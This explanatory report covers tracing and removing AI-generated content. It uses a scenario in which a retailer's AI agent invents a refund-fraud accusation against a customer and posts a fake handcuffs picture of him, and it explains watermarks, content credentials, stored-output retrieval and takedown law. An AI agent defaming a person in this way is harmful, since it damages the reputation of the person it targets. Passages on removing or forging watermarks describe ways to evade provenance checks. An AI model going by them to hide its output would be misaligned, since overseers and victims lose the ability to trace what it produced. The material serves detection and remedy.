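A true match doesn't show that the model came up with the content. Anthropic says that a detected mark means Claude may have processed the text, which includes proofreading, translating or summarising somebody else's work. The strength of the mark depends on how many words Claude chose. Correcting ten commas in a long letter may leave too little to detect, while a translation of the letter carries a full mark because Claude chooses every word. If one of the retailer's customers wrote an accusation against Weil in German and had Claude translate it into English, the detector would report a match even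 though the accusation came entirely from the customer.

*Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) criticises the watermark because the EU law exempts standard editing such as grammar correction. The software marks whatever the model writes and can't tell a full draft from corrected punctuation. People who use Claude to polish their own writing could therefore be suspected of having had a machine write it.

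A match also doesn't identify who was using the model. The retailer's agent and a student writing an essay get the same Claude watermark, and Anthropic says nothing in it can reveal a user, an organisation or a chat. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. For Weil, a match narrows the search to one provider's customers, of whom there may be hundreds of millions.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, notes that some watermarking techniques encode a longer message instead of a single yes or no. A provider could in principle give each user a separate code. Telling 500 million users apart would take 29 bits, or 29 yes-or-no answers that the detector has to read correctly, and a short post may not contain enough free word choices for that. Such a code would also tie everything a person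 writes with the model to their account, including anonymous posts that harm nobody.

A more limited option is for the operator to add its own mark. Some methods insert selected words into finished text, so they don't need access to the model's probabilities. The retailer could use one to distinguish its agent's posts from those of the provider's other customers. This would change some of the wording, and only the retailer could run the check unless it shared the key.

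A negative result is weaker evidence than a match. Anthropic's key can't identify text from another company's model, so an investigator would have to ask each provider in turn. Puccetti describes a central verifier that would, on a user's behalf, look for authentic metadata first and then send the text to every participating provider's detector. But more detectors mean more false alarms. With five providers and a 1% false positive rate at each, a human-written text would have about a 5% chance of matching at least one.

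A watermark match can point to the wrong provider, because a model trained on another model's watermarked output can reproduce traces of that watermark in its own text.

### Forgery and the limits of any watermark

Marking methods that survive significant editing help an investigator recognise an edited copy, but Puccetti finds that they are also open to forgery, because a third party can change what a text says without removing its mark. Suppose Claude wrote, in a longer message, that Weil had not committed fraud. If someone deleted the word "not", nearly all the marked words would remain, and the detector would still connect the accusation to Claude.

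Signed metadata, by contrast, is hard to forge but easy to remove. According to Puccetti, using both methods helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a forger can remove the signature and alter the remaining watermarked text. An operator accused on the basis of a watermark alone therefore has a reasonable defence.

Removal has a theoretical side too. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

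- The attacker can judge whether a changed output is still as good an answer to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from the starting text to a wide range of other good answers.

The result holds even if the key is secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the provider uses. Intuitively, a detector with few false alarms must treat most good answers as unmarked, so an attacker always has plenty of unmarked answers to reach. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks. It lowered average z-scores from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6, below the level needed for detection, with only a slight loss of quality by a separate AI judge's ratings.

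The paper argues that both assumptions usually hold in practice and will become easier to satisfy as models improve. The first is hard to dispute now that cheap models can grade text. The second fails in some cases, such as when a prompt has only one good answer, but such an answer can't carry a watermark either.

The theorem matters less for retraction than it may seem to, because its attacker will accept any good answer to the prompt, even one with a different meaning. Somebody spreading the accusation against Weil has to keep its meaning, so they are left with ordinary paraphrasing, which Zhang and colleagues describe as having had mixed success against the more robust schemes. Most people who repost something also just copy and paste it without trying to remove a watermark, and Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks remain useful for tracking an exact text. The theorem is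 a more serious problem when the operator itself wants to hide that its model was involved.

### Matching against stored outputs

A provider that saves every answer its models give can trace a text back to them without using a watermark. *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed this method. When somebody submits a suspicious text, software searches the saved answers for the one closest to it in wording or meaning, and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

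In a test on 15 million stored outputs, searching for a match recognised between 80% and 97% of paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, and wrongly matched 1% of human-written ones. The search copes with paraphrasing because it can compare meanings, whereas a watermark depends on the particular words. The test used an older model and a collection that is small by today's standards. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users produces far more text, and the more answers a provider stores, the more often an unrelated text will resemble one of them by chance.

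A chance match is less likely when the text is distinctive. "We are sorry for the delay to your order" would match thousands of stored answers, so it couldn't be traced to any one of them. A post accusing Jonas Weil of refund fraud would probably match very few, perhaps only those from the session that produced it. The method should therefore work best on texts that name a person and make a specific claim, even if they are too short for a watermark detector.

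If the provider stores each answer with its time, model version and account, a match can identify the session that produced the text. Stored answers also expose forgeries that a watermark would miss. If someone deleted "not" from a sentence about Weil, staff can compare the forum post with the stored answer and see the change. But an accused company controls its own records, so an outside investigator would want evidence that nobody had altered them.

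The main drawback is the loss of privacy. To trace the rare harmful text, a provider has to keep everyone's conversations, including those about illnesses, divorces and complaints against employers. These records attract hackers and anyone who can get a court order. Keeping them also conflicts with promises to delete conversations, such as those OpenAI made to ChatGPT users.

The search service creates a further risk, even if nobody breaks into the database. A manager who receives an anonymous complaint could submit it to find out whether an employee wrote it with a chatbot. Even a "yes" would reveal that the chatbot was used, and an account name would expose the employee. A provider could reduce this risk by limiting who can search, answering only yes or no, and releasing the session record only under a legal order. It could also store hashes of runs of words instead of the text. The hashes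 would match close copies but not thorough paraphrases, and someone who already had a text could still confirm where it came from.

Perhaps for these reasons, Puccetti recommends logging for general-purpose chatbots only as a possible addition to watermarks and metadata. Logging has a larger role in the study's discussion of schools, where tutors could read the logs to see how students had used a self-contained AI system.

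An operator can trace copied text more easily than a provider can, because it has to search only its own agent's output. The furniture retailer probably already logs that output, so staff can search the logs for Weil's name, find the session, and compare the original post with the copy on the forum without needing a watermark. Watermarks are more useful to outsiders who don't yet know which company to ask, and they can outlast the logs. If the retailer deletes its logs after 30 days and the forum copy turns up in the third month, a detector may still identify the provider, but the retailer will have no record of the session that produced the text.

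## Tracing images, audio and video with watermarks and content credentials

The picture of Jonas Weil in handcuffs is easier to trace than the written accusation that went with it. A short post has perhaps a few dozen free word choices in which to hide a watermark, while a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, most of which software can shift slightly without anyone noticing. Because a picture is a file, it can also carry a signed statement of where it came from.

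That signed statement is a content credential. It holds more information than a watermark but is much easier to lose, so some providers now use both.

### What a content credential contains

An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes the C2PA standard for these credentials. The standard covers real photographs as well as AI output. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica sold the first consumer camera with built-in credentials in October 2023, and image generators now attach them too.

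Suppose the furniture retailer's agent made the handcuffs picture with one of OpenAI's image models. When the model finishes, OpenAI's software takes four steps:

1. It writes a set of statements about the file, for example that an AI model generated it, which model that was, and when.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and adds it to the statements, which ties them to this file and no other.
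3. It signs the package with OpenAI's secret key and adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to OpenAI.
4. It stores the package, called a manifest, inside the file.

Anyone with the file can then check it with software that recomputes the hash, tests the signature, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If someone has altered the statements or the picture, the hash or the signature will not match. The list is needed because anybody can create a key and sign a file under a name that resembles OpenAI's. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that the coalition decides who belongs in the system through a certification programme, which covers the products that write and check credentials and the authorities that issue certificates.

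If someone later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program can add a new signed manifest that refers to the old one, so the file carries a history of its edits.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises some advocates of the content credentials standard for overstating its guarantee. The specification promises only that checking software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. The hash skips an "exclusion range". Some gap is unavoidable, because the manifest sits inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself. But a change to anything else in the range goes unnoticed, and the paper argues that a good system should detect a change to any bit of the file, including other metadata.

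A content credential also covers only recorded information. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a valid signature can't reveal an edit that no program logged.

The most useful entry for tracing may be the time of generation. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the manual for its checking service, gives a sample result that lists the issuer, the model and the time to the second. The retailer could look up that time in its agent's logs and find the session that produced the picture. An outsider without those logs can trace the picture only to the provider, and OpenAI tells users not to infer an account or an individual creator from a result.

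### How a watermark gets into the pixels

The text watermarks described earlier influence the choice of words while the model is writing. Google's image watermark, which belongs to the same SynthID family, works on the finished picture. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes a picture and returns one that looks the same but contains the mark. The decoder takes any picture and produces a score for how likely it is to be marked. In outline, training repeats these steps over a very large number of pictures:

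1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. Software alters the marked picture at random, for example by compressing, cropping or rotating it, and does the same to unmarked pictures.
3. The decoder judges which pictures are marked.
4. The training program adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, while keeping each marked picture close to its original.

Written as a formula, the aim is to choose the two networks that

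minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ] subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random alteration. The penalty ℓ is high when the decoder gives the wrong answer, with +1 standing for "marked" and −1 for "unmarked". The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. E is the average over all pictures and alterations. The condition on the right keeps d, the visible difference between the original and marked pictures, within ε, the most that the designers will accept.

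A larger ε makes the mark survive more damage, but people may see it. To check that the mark was invisible, team members tried to pick the marked picture from each pair. They aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. Some pictures have nowhere to hide a signal, and Google leaves certain flat-coloured logos and nearly uniform images unmarked, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). A fake company logo might therefore carry no watermark even if a participating model generated it.

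Rijo reports that in Google DeepMind's tests, the version of SynthID for partner companies detected 99.72% of marked pictures across 30 kinds of alteration, against 83.37% for the next best method. The engineers set the decoder's threshold to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. In the hardest case, which combined several strong alterations, SynthID detected 98.06% and the best alternative 55.96%. Text watermarks do much worse, even when more false positives are allowed.

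The mark can also carry a message, or payload. The partner version fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which is ample room for a session number. A short text may not have enough room for one. Gowal and colleagues describe using the payload to distinguish models, users and deployments, but the public checking tools don't show who made a picture. A provider that put a session number into every image would make tracing much easier, with the same loss of privacy as with text.

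Detecting a watermark is a separate task from reading its payload, which is the message it carries. A badly damaged copy may still show that a picture came from a participating company even when the rest of the payload is unreadable.

Audio and video watermarks follow the same principle. The audio watermark is in the sound wave itself. For video, the software marks each frame individually and treats the soundtrack separately, so a detector can find a watermark in the sound between the tenth and twentieth seconds and none in the pictures. This would help detect a generated voice laid over real footage. Results may be unreliable for very short audio clips.

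### One picture on its way across the internet

Since May 19, 2026, OpenAI has put both content credentials and a SynthID watermark on its images. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), this applies to images from ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API that other companies build on. OpenAI had used content credentials since 2024, and it added SynthID because images often lose their credentials when people or platforms handle them. On July 31 it extended the watermark to audio. The retailer's picture would therefore start with both marks and lose them at different points.

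Whether a file keeps its content credentials depends on how someone saves it. When The Decoder tested a video from OpenAI's Sora, the download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. An agent could also remove them by accident, for example by resizing a picture with ordinary software before posting it. The watermark is in the pixels, so it survives both "Save as" and resizing.

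Social media platforms usually make their own copy of an uploaded picture and drop the metadata. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted 17 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026, then downloaded them again. Most of the original signals had disappeared, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for. This suggests that SynthID survives ordinary platform processing. But only a handful of the files carried it, so the test can't give a reliable survival rate.

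A screenshot is a new file made from what is on the screen, so it contains no credential, even if the platform had kept the original image's. The watermark usually survives, but it is somewhat weaker if the screen showed the image at a reduced size.

**Crop.** Cropping a picture removes part of the watermark and shifts the rest, so the detector has to work out the new alignment. *PP-Mark* (2026) tests its own research system on pictures cropped to 75% of their area and enlarged to the original size. With at most 1% false positives, the detector found 87% of the marked pictures from one image model and 74% of a sample of only 50 from another. Heavy compression did less harm, leaving 94% detectable.

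| Step | Content credential | Watermark | Perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Survives if the original file is intact | Survives | Matches |
| Upload to a platform that strips metadata | Lost | Usually survives | Usually matches |
| Screenshot | Lost | Usually survives, perhaps weaker | Usually matches if the picture fills the frame |
| Crop | Lost | Often survives | Matches after a small crop, may fail after a large one |

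Someone who sets out to remove a watermark is more likely to succeed than accidents or everyday edits are. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites a proof that generative AI can be used to remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks, and practical attacks that copied a watermark from one picture onto another. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detection tools from 13 AI companies. It found tools from six and fooled all but one.

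### Finding a lost credential again

The screenshot of the handcuffs picture doesn't include the record of who made the picture and when. If the provider stored a copy of that record, an investigator can use the picture itself to find it.

The provider assigns each picture a number when generating it, stores the picture's manifest in a database under that number, and embeds the number in a watermark. A checker who later finds a screenshot reads the number and fetches the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* describes this as the best division of labour between watermark and manifest, since a watermark carries little information but can last long enough to reconnect a picture with a fuller record kept elsewhere.

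The provider stores a perceptual hash of the picture next to the manifest. To trace a screenshot, the checker computes its hash and searches the database for the closest match. This method doesn't change the picture, so an operator that has the original file can still set it up after an incident. However, the search can return a different picture that looks similar.

In both cases, someone should compare the found copy with the stored picture. An attacker who copies a watermark onto a new fake also copies the number, so the lookup would return a genuine record of a different picture.

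If the lookup works for Weil's picture, it recovers the time of generation, which the retailer can use to find the session in its own logs. Neither method helps if the provider kept no record. For a SynthID match, OpenAI's checker can report the model and time when they are available, but both fields are empty in OpenAI's published example.

Sometimes a picture's watermark and credential conflict. Suppose a newspaper downloads an AI-generated picture from a social network after its original credential has been removed, then crops it in a photo program that adds a new one. The program has no record of the picture's history, so the new credential is valid but lists only the crop. The SynthID watermark is still in the pixels. *Authenticated Contradictions* finds that watermarks survive standard editing well enough to produce such conflicts. Both marks are correct in this example, because the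 watermark concerns the picture's origin and the credential concerns the newspaper's edit. A tool that reads only the credential would miss the AI origin, so investigators should always test for both.

### Google's public detector

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on October 7, 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). A year earlier, only selected journalists and researchers could use it. Weil can therefore test the picture himself, but not the text of the accusation.

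Google's detector accepts images, video and audio. It recognises marked output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow soon. Users have to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Google confirmed to Simons (2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*) that there were no alternatives.

Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026). In May 2026 the figures were 100 billion and 60,000 years.

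The tool suits one person checking one picture better than an operator looking for hundreds of copies. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that it has daily limits and that its terms forbid bulk checks by software. If 400 accounts had reposted altered versions of the picture, the retailer's staff would have to upload them by hand over several days. OpenAI lets software submit files to its own checker, but that tool looks only for OpenAI's marks, and companies must apply to exceed a strict rate limit. Such restrictions make sense because someone with unlimited attempts could keep changing a picture until the detector missed it. Gowal and colleagues list query limits among the possible defences.

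A positive result means that a participating company's AI probably generated or edited the file. It doesn't show which, so a real photograph of Weil with a retouched background could give the same result as an image generated entirely by AI. For video and audio, the detector at least shows which segments contain the watermark.

False positives should be very rare, but Google hasn't published a rate for the portal. Google's checking tools together handle more than a million requests a day, so the 0.1% false positive rate used in the 2025 tests could mean up to about 1,000 false positives a day.

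A negative result doesn't show that a person made the picture. The picture may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, it may have been made before the company adopted SynthID, or editing may have damaged the signal. The first case is common. When Rijsbosch and colleagues examined the output of ten popular AI tools, they found SynthID in files from only three: Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. Files from Adobe and from xAI's Grok had content credentials but no SynthID. If a platform strips the credentials from a Grok picture, Google's detector would probably find nothing to identify it as AI-generated.

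### Who has to mark and label

Until recently, companies marked their AI-generated output voluntarily. The European Union, California and China now require marking by law, with different duties for the companies that make AI models, the people who publish the output, and the platforms that spread it.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. Providers must add machine-readable marks to their models' output, for example in metadata or as a watermark. Anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial. The law defines a deepfake as an AI-made or manipulated image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

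The handcuffs picture fits that definition. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, it doesn't matter whether the maker intended to deceive anyone. The retailer would therefore have had to label the picture when its agent posted it, even though no employee knew of the post. A private person who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons is exempt, and Rijsbosch and colleagues think this exemption could cover a large share of social media users.

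A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with Article 50 and includes standard icons for visible labels. OpenAI cites its commitments under the code as a reason for extending its marks to every type of output.

| | Hidden marks | Visible labels | Platforms | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Digital Services Act for platforms | Providers must add them | Whoever makes a deepfake must disclose it, unless acting privately | The largest must reduce serious risks, and labelling is one listed way | August 2, 2026, with a four-month grace period for older systems |
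| California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | Large providers must add them to images, audio and video | Large providers must offer users the option | Large ones must show provenance data and may not knowingly strip it | August 2, 2026; 2027 for platforms |
| China's labelling measures | Providers must add them to metadata | Providers must add them where content could mislead the public | Must check uploads for marks and label them | September 1, 2025 |

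California also requires large providers to offer a free public detection tool. Its rule for platforms could matter more, because it addresses the step where the picture of Weil lost its credential. If platforms kept the credentials, an investigator could read them from many copies without needing a watermark or a database.

The EU's rules for platforms are looser. The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It mentions prominent labels on deepfakes as a measure these services could take, but doesn't specify what the labels should look like or how to detect the deepfakes.

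Providers are relying more on invisible watermarks. In August 2026, Google began letting users leave the visible watermark off AI content while keeping the invisible one, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026). People scrolling past such a picture will learn that it is synthetic only if the poster or the platform labels it.

### Whether platforms show the labels

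Several groups have posted AI-made files on platforms to see whether they would be labelled, and the early results were poor. In 2025 the *Washington Post* posted one Sora video with intact credentials on eight platforms. None kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was artificial, according to the text in the AI Incident Database. The same autumn, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%.

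Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. Some platforms missed content made by another company's AI. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, noted that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

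Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their test in September 2026, after Article 50 took effect. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. The improvement since 2025 is probably real, but these percentages are rough. One more label on YouTube would have raised its rate by 12.5 points, and the 2025 and 2026 tests used different AI tools and platforms.

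Platforms labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini. OpenAI's files also carried credentials and SynthID, but platforms labelled only four of seven. TikTok and YouTube missed the others, although YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI in March. So a provider can mark its output with both methods and still get no label, and a platform that once recognised a company's marks may miss them months later.

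Labels are less common on the posts that people actually see. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for topics such as war, floods and elections, and checked a sample of the posts by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, and 14 of them had a platform label. Across all the deepfakes they found, including those from searches for AI-related words, the median post had 160,000 views. The true share without labels may be higher, because the reviewers counted only pictures with clear signs of generation and could have missed the most convincing ones.

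Even a correct label can be hard to notice. About the post itself, 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were visible there. Users had to open the description to find the others.

Platforms can also label a real photograph as AI-generated, and the photographer may have no formal way to correct it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 13 platforms say they label AI content automatically, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal a wrong label.

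An operator that has published something harmful should therefore not count on the platform to label it as AI-made. The retailer can add a visible label and a correction to its own post within minutes, but it can't add them to reposts.

### The objection that only honest actors mark

Critics argue that watermarks and credentials miss the people who want to deceive, since they will remove the credential or use a model that adds no marks. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes a version of this argument about C2PA. Since anyone can strip the metadata, credentials would deter deception only if people treated every file without them as suspect. That would require nearly all files, including real photographs, to carry credentials, and platforms everywhere to preserve them. Treating files without credentials as suspect today would cast doubt on most genuine pictures online.

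The argument is strong when the question is whether a stranger's picture is real, but much weaker when a company's own AI system has misbehaved. The provider marked the handcuffs picture automatically, before anybody knew it would cause trouble, and the agent posted it without trying to hide where it came from. Most people who reposted it used a share button or took a screenshot, and a good watermark survives both.

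A downloaded image model, however, may add no watermark, just as a downloaded text model may not. The agent may also use a tool whose files have only metadata, which the first upload destroys. An operator can avoid both problems by checking in advance which marks remain on its agent's pictures after they are uploaded to the platforms where the agent posts.

Because the provider marks everything, a negative result is also more useful to the operator than to the public. Suppose a second, uglier picture of Weil appears, and people assume that the retailer's agent made that one too. The retailer knows that its image model always adds SynthID. If the detector misses only 0.28% of marked pictures, as in Google DeepMind's tests, a negative result would lower the probability that the agent made the picture from, say, 50% to about 0.3%.

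That calculation assumes that nobody removed the mark on purpose. If there is a 10% chance that someone would have removed it, the probability after a clean result is about 9%, almost all of it from possible tampering. The quality of the detector then hardly matters, and the retailer has to search its own logs for the second picture.

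## Getting copies removed from platforms and search engines

The furniture retailer's staff or Jonas Weil himself must find other people's reposts of the accusation against him, by searching for his name or checking pictures for a watermark, and then ask each platform to remove them. The platform's response depends largely on what the post shows. In the United States, a platform risks a fine if it leaves up a fake nude picture of Weil after a valid request, but it usually risks nothing by leaving up a fake picture of him in handcuffs.

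### What goes into a notice

A person requesting a takedown usually fills in a form with the post's web address, an explanation of what is wrong with it, and their contact details. Staff or software at the platform then check whether they can find the post, whether the person is allowed to make the request, and whether the post breaks a law or the platform's rules.

| Route | Who can file | What it covers | Deadline |
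|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own rules | Usually any user | Whatever the platform prohibits | Only what the platform sets itself |
| US copyright notice | The copyright owner or an agent | Copies of the owner's work | Prompt removal, with no fixed number of hours |
| US Take It Down Act | The person shown, or someone they authorise | Intimate images, real or AI-made | 48 hours |
| EU Digital Services Act | Anyone | Anything illegal under EU or national law | A timely decision, with no fixed number of hours |

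Weil and the retailer should coordinate their requests. Weil can use forms that are open only to the person shown in the picture, and the retailer can explain that its own agent invented the accusation and generated the picture. A moderator can see that a picture is nude but can't tell from a post whether a man committed refund fraud, so a signed admission from the company that published the claim is about the best evidence a moderator could get.

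The forms can be hard to use. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) compared how seven large online services, including Google Search, handle reports of intimate images. It found the processes cumbersome and opaque, and most of the services favoured keeping a reported image visible over removing it as a precaution. It also criticises reporting tools that hide a post only from the person who reported it, so Weil should check whether a reported post is gone using a browser that isn't logged in to his account.

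### Removal and delisting

A search engine can delist a page, which means leaving it out of search results, but it can't remove the page from somebody else's website. Anyone with the address can still open it, and other search engines may still list it. Delisting helps most when people find the content by searching for a name, as an employer checking on Weil might. It does little to stop a post from spreading through social media feeds.

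Search engines tend to act much faster than websites do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, studied copyright notices filed against intimate images. Among notices filed for non-commercial reasons, Google delisted more than half of the reported addresses within 48 hours. The websites removed only 5.39% in that time and took more than 45 days to remove the median address. The most frequently reported sites in this group were small ones, not the big platforms.

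Asking the website and the search engine at the same time therefore makes sense, because delisting can reduce readership during the weeks before the page disappears, if it ever does. Google has a form for fake intimate images, but the handcuffs picture doesn't qualify. In the EU, Weil could instead use data protection law to ask Google to drop the page from searches for his name, on the grounds that the accusation is false.

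### The same pictures, reported in two ways

A 2024 experiment on X suggests that platforms respond more to the legal basis of a notice than to the harm it describes. At the time, copyright law required X to act on copyright notices, but no US federal law required platforms to remove intimate images. X did have its own policy against non-consensual nudity.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, generated five nude pictures of fictional women and checked that the women resembled no real person. They posted each picture ten times from ten new accounts. Then, posing as the women shown, they reported 25 of the 50 posts under the nudity policy and the other 25 as copyright infringements.

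X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours, after about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the other 25 posts in three weeks and took no action against the accounts that had posted those.

The experiment was small. X seemed to process all the copyright reports about one picture together, so the 25 removals reflect perhaps five decisions. The accounts were new and each post had about eight views, so the results may not apply to a picture that is spreading quickly. But a difference of 25 removals to 0 between reports about identical pictures is hard to explain by chance. Li told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, that legal pressure gets platforms to act and relying on their goodwill does not.

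Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims. The photographer normally owns the copyright, and the photographer of an intimate picture may be the abuser. A picture made entirely by AI may have no copyright owner. A takedown notice must also include the sender's name and address, which X passes on to the person who posted the picture.

In a preliminary test, the researchers also reported one copy of a picture and left another unreported. The unreported copy stayed up, even when the same account had posted both, so someone trying to remove a picture would have had to report every copy.

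### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Take It Down Act tries to fix both problems for intimate images published without the consent of the people in them. It became law in May 2025 and immediately made publishing such images a crime. Platforms had another year before they had to comply, and since May 19, 2026 they have had to remove these images on request. The Act covers real pictures and "digital forgeries", which include AI-generated ones.

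A valid request needs four things, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026):

- the signature of the person shown or of someone they have authorised
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual
- contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts" to remove "known identical copies". The Act applies mainly to services built around what users post, such as social media, messaging and gaming platforms. It excludes email providers and sites that mostly publish material they select themselves, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. If the retailer's agent had emailed a fake nude picture to 40 customers, the Act would not have required the email providers to remove it.

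The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. In its guide, the FTC tells platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, give each request a tracking number, and explain any refusal. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report fake intimate images on all but Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account.

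Enforcement against platforms appears limited to letters so far. In May 2026 the FTC (2026) reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties, and opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply. It also sent warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn pictures of clothed people into sexual images, as Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance* reported. In the warning, the FTC mentioned the lack of a process for requesting removal but said the letter was not a formal finding of a violation. Criminal cases have moved faster. Prosecutors had won a conviction under the Act by the time the removal duty took effect, and they announced two arrests soon afterwards.

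It isn't yet clear how well the 48-hour rule works. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish figures on intimate images, as Harlan and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't count late or mistaken removals. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (February 2026) found that new US regulation did not suppress activity on three deepfake forums. But it came out before the removal duty began, so it provides little evidence about whether platforms now respond to notices.

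### How a platform finds the other copies

To remove copies that nobody has reported, a platform needs a way to recognise them. The usual method is a perceptual hash, which changes little when a picture does. A very simple version takes three steps:

1. Software shrinks the picture to a grid of 4 by 4 squares and converts it to grey.
2. It calculates the average brightness of the 16 squares.
3. It writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others.

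Suppose the handcuffs picture has an average brightness of 121, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the first square in the third row has a brightness of 120, so it gets a 0. Then somebody trims the left edge and reposts the picture. The same square now has a brightness of 125, so it gets a 1. The other squares change a little, but none crosses the average, so the new code differs from the old one in a single bit.

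The software counts the differing bits and reports a match if the number is no higher than a threshold, here 3:

| Picture | Hash | Differing bits | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1100 1100 0011 0011 | 0 | Yes |
| Copy with the edge trimmed | 1100 1100 1011 0011 | 1 | Yes |
| Copy cropped to the face and hands | 1110 1000 0111 0001 | 4 | No |
| Unrelated picture | 1010 0110 0101 1001 | 8 | No |

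A threshold of 4 would also catch the heavily cropped copy, but it would produce more false matches. If each bit of an unrelated picture were as random as a coin toss, about 1% of unrelated pictures would come within 3 bits of the original, and nearly 4% would come within 4. Longer codes reduce this problem. With 64 bits and a threshold of 12, the same proportion as 3 out of 16, an unrelated picture would match about once in four million comparisons. The real rate is higher because pictures have a lot in common. Many portraits, for example, have a bright face in the middle of a dark background.

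A cryptographic hash would fail to match even a copy of an image with a trimmed edge. With a typical 256-bit hash, the hashes of the original and the trimmed copy would differ by about 128 bits. The hashes of two unrelated files also differ by about 128 bits, so no threshold could separate near-copies from different pictures.

The choice of hash affects how much protection the Take It Down Act gives. A trimmed copy is arguably not "identical", and Orrick notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. A platform that used only cryptographic hashes could therefore argue that it had complied while thousands of trimmed copies stayed up. Orrick advises platforms to consider perceptual hashing, but an edited copy can still fall outside the matching threshold, and the person shown then has to report it separately.

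Perceptual hashes can also match images that should stay up. The software would flag a news article that reproduces the handcuffs picture to debunk it. If somebody uses AI to undress a person in a holiday photo and leaves the rest unchanged, the fake and the original may have similar hashes, and a platform could block the original. A person should review uncertain matches before the platform acts on them.

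### Lists that platforms share

A hash that only one platform holds doesn't stop people from uploading the same picture elsewhere, but shared lists of hashes help. An adult can use StopNCII.org to calculate the hash of an intimate image on their own phone or computer, so the picture never leaves the device. The service passes the hash to participating companies, which compare it with what their users upload. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for pictures of people under 18, called Take It Down, which is separate from the Take It Down Act.

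Platforms can also add to these lists. The FTC suggests that after removing an intimate image, a platform should consider sending its hash to the service that covers the age of the person shown. An operator whose model has produced such images could do the same before deleting them, since the hash can't be calculated without the image.

The lists protect people only on platforms that use them. They don't reach the private groups where, as Indicator notes, many fake nudes circulate in disappearing messages. They also cover only intimate images, so Weil couldn't submit the handcuffs picture. The retailer could calculate a hash itself and offer it to each platform, but no platform would have to use it.

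### Grok's sexualised images on X

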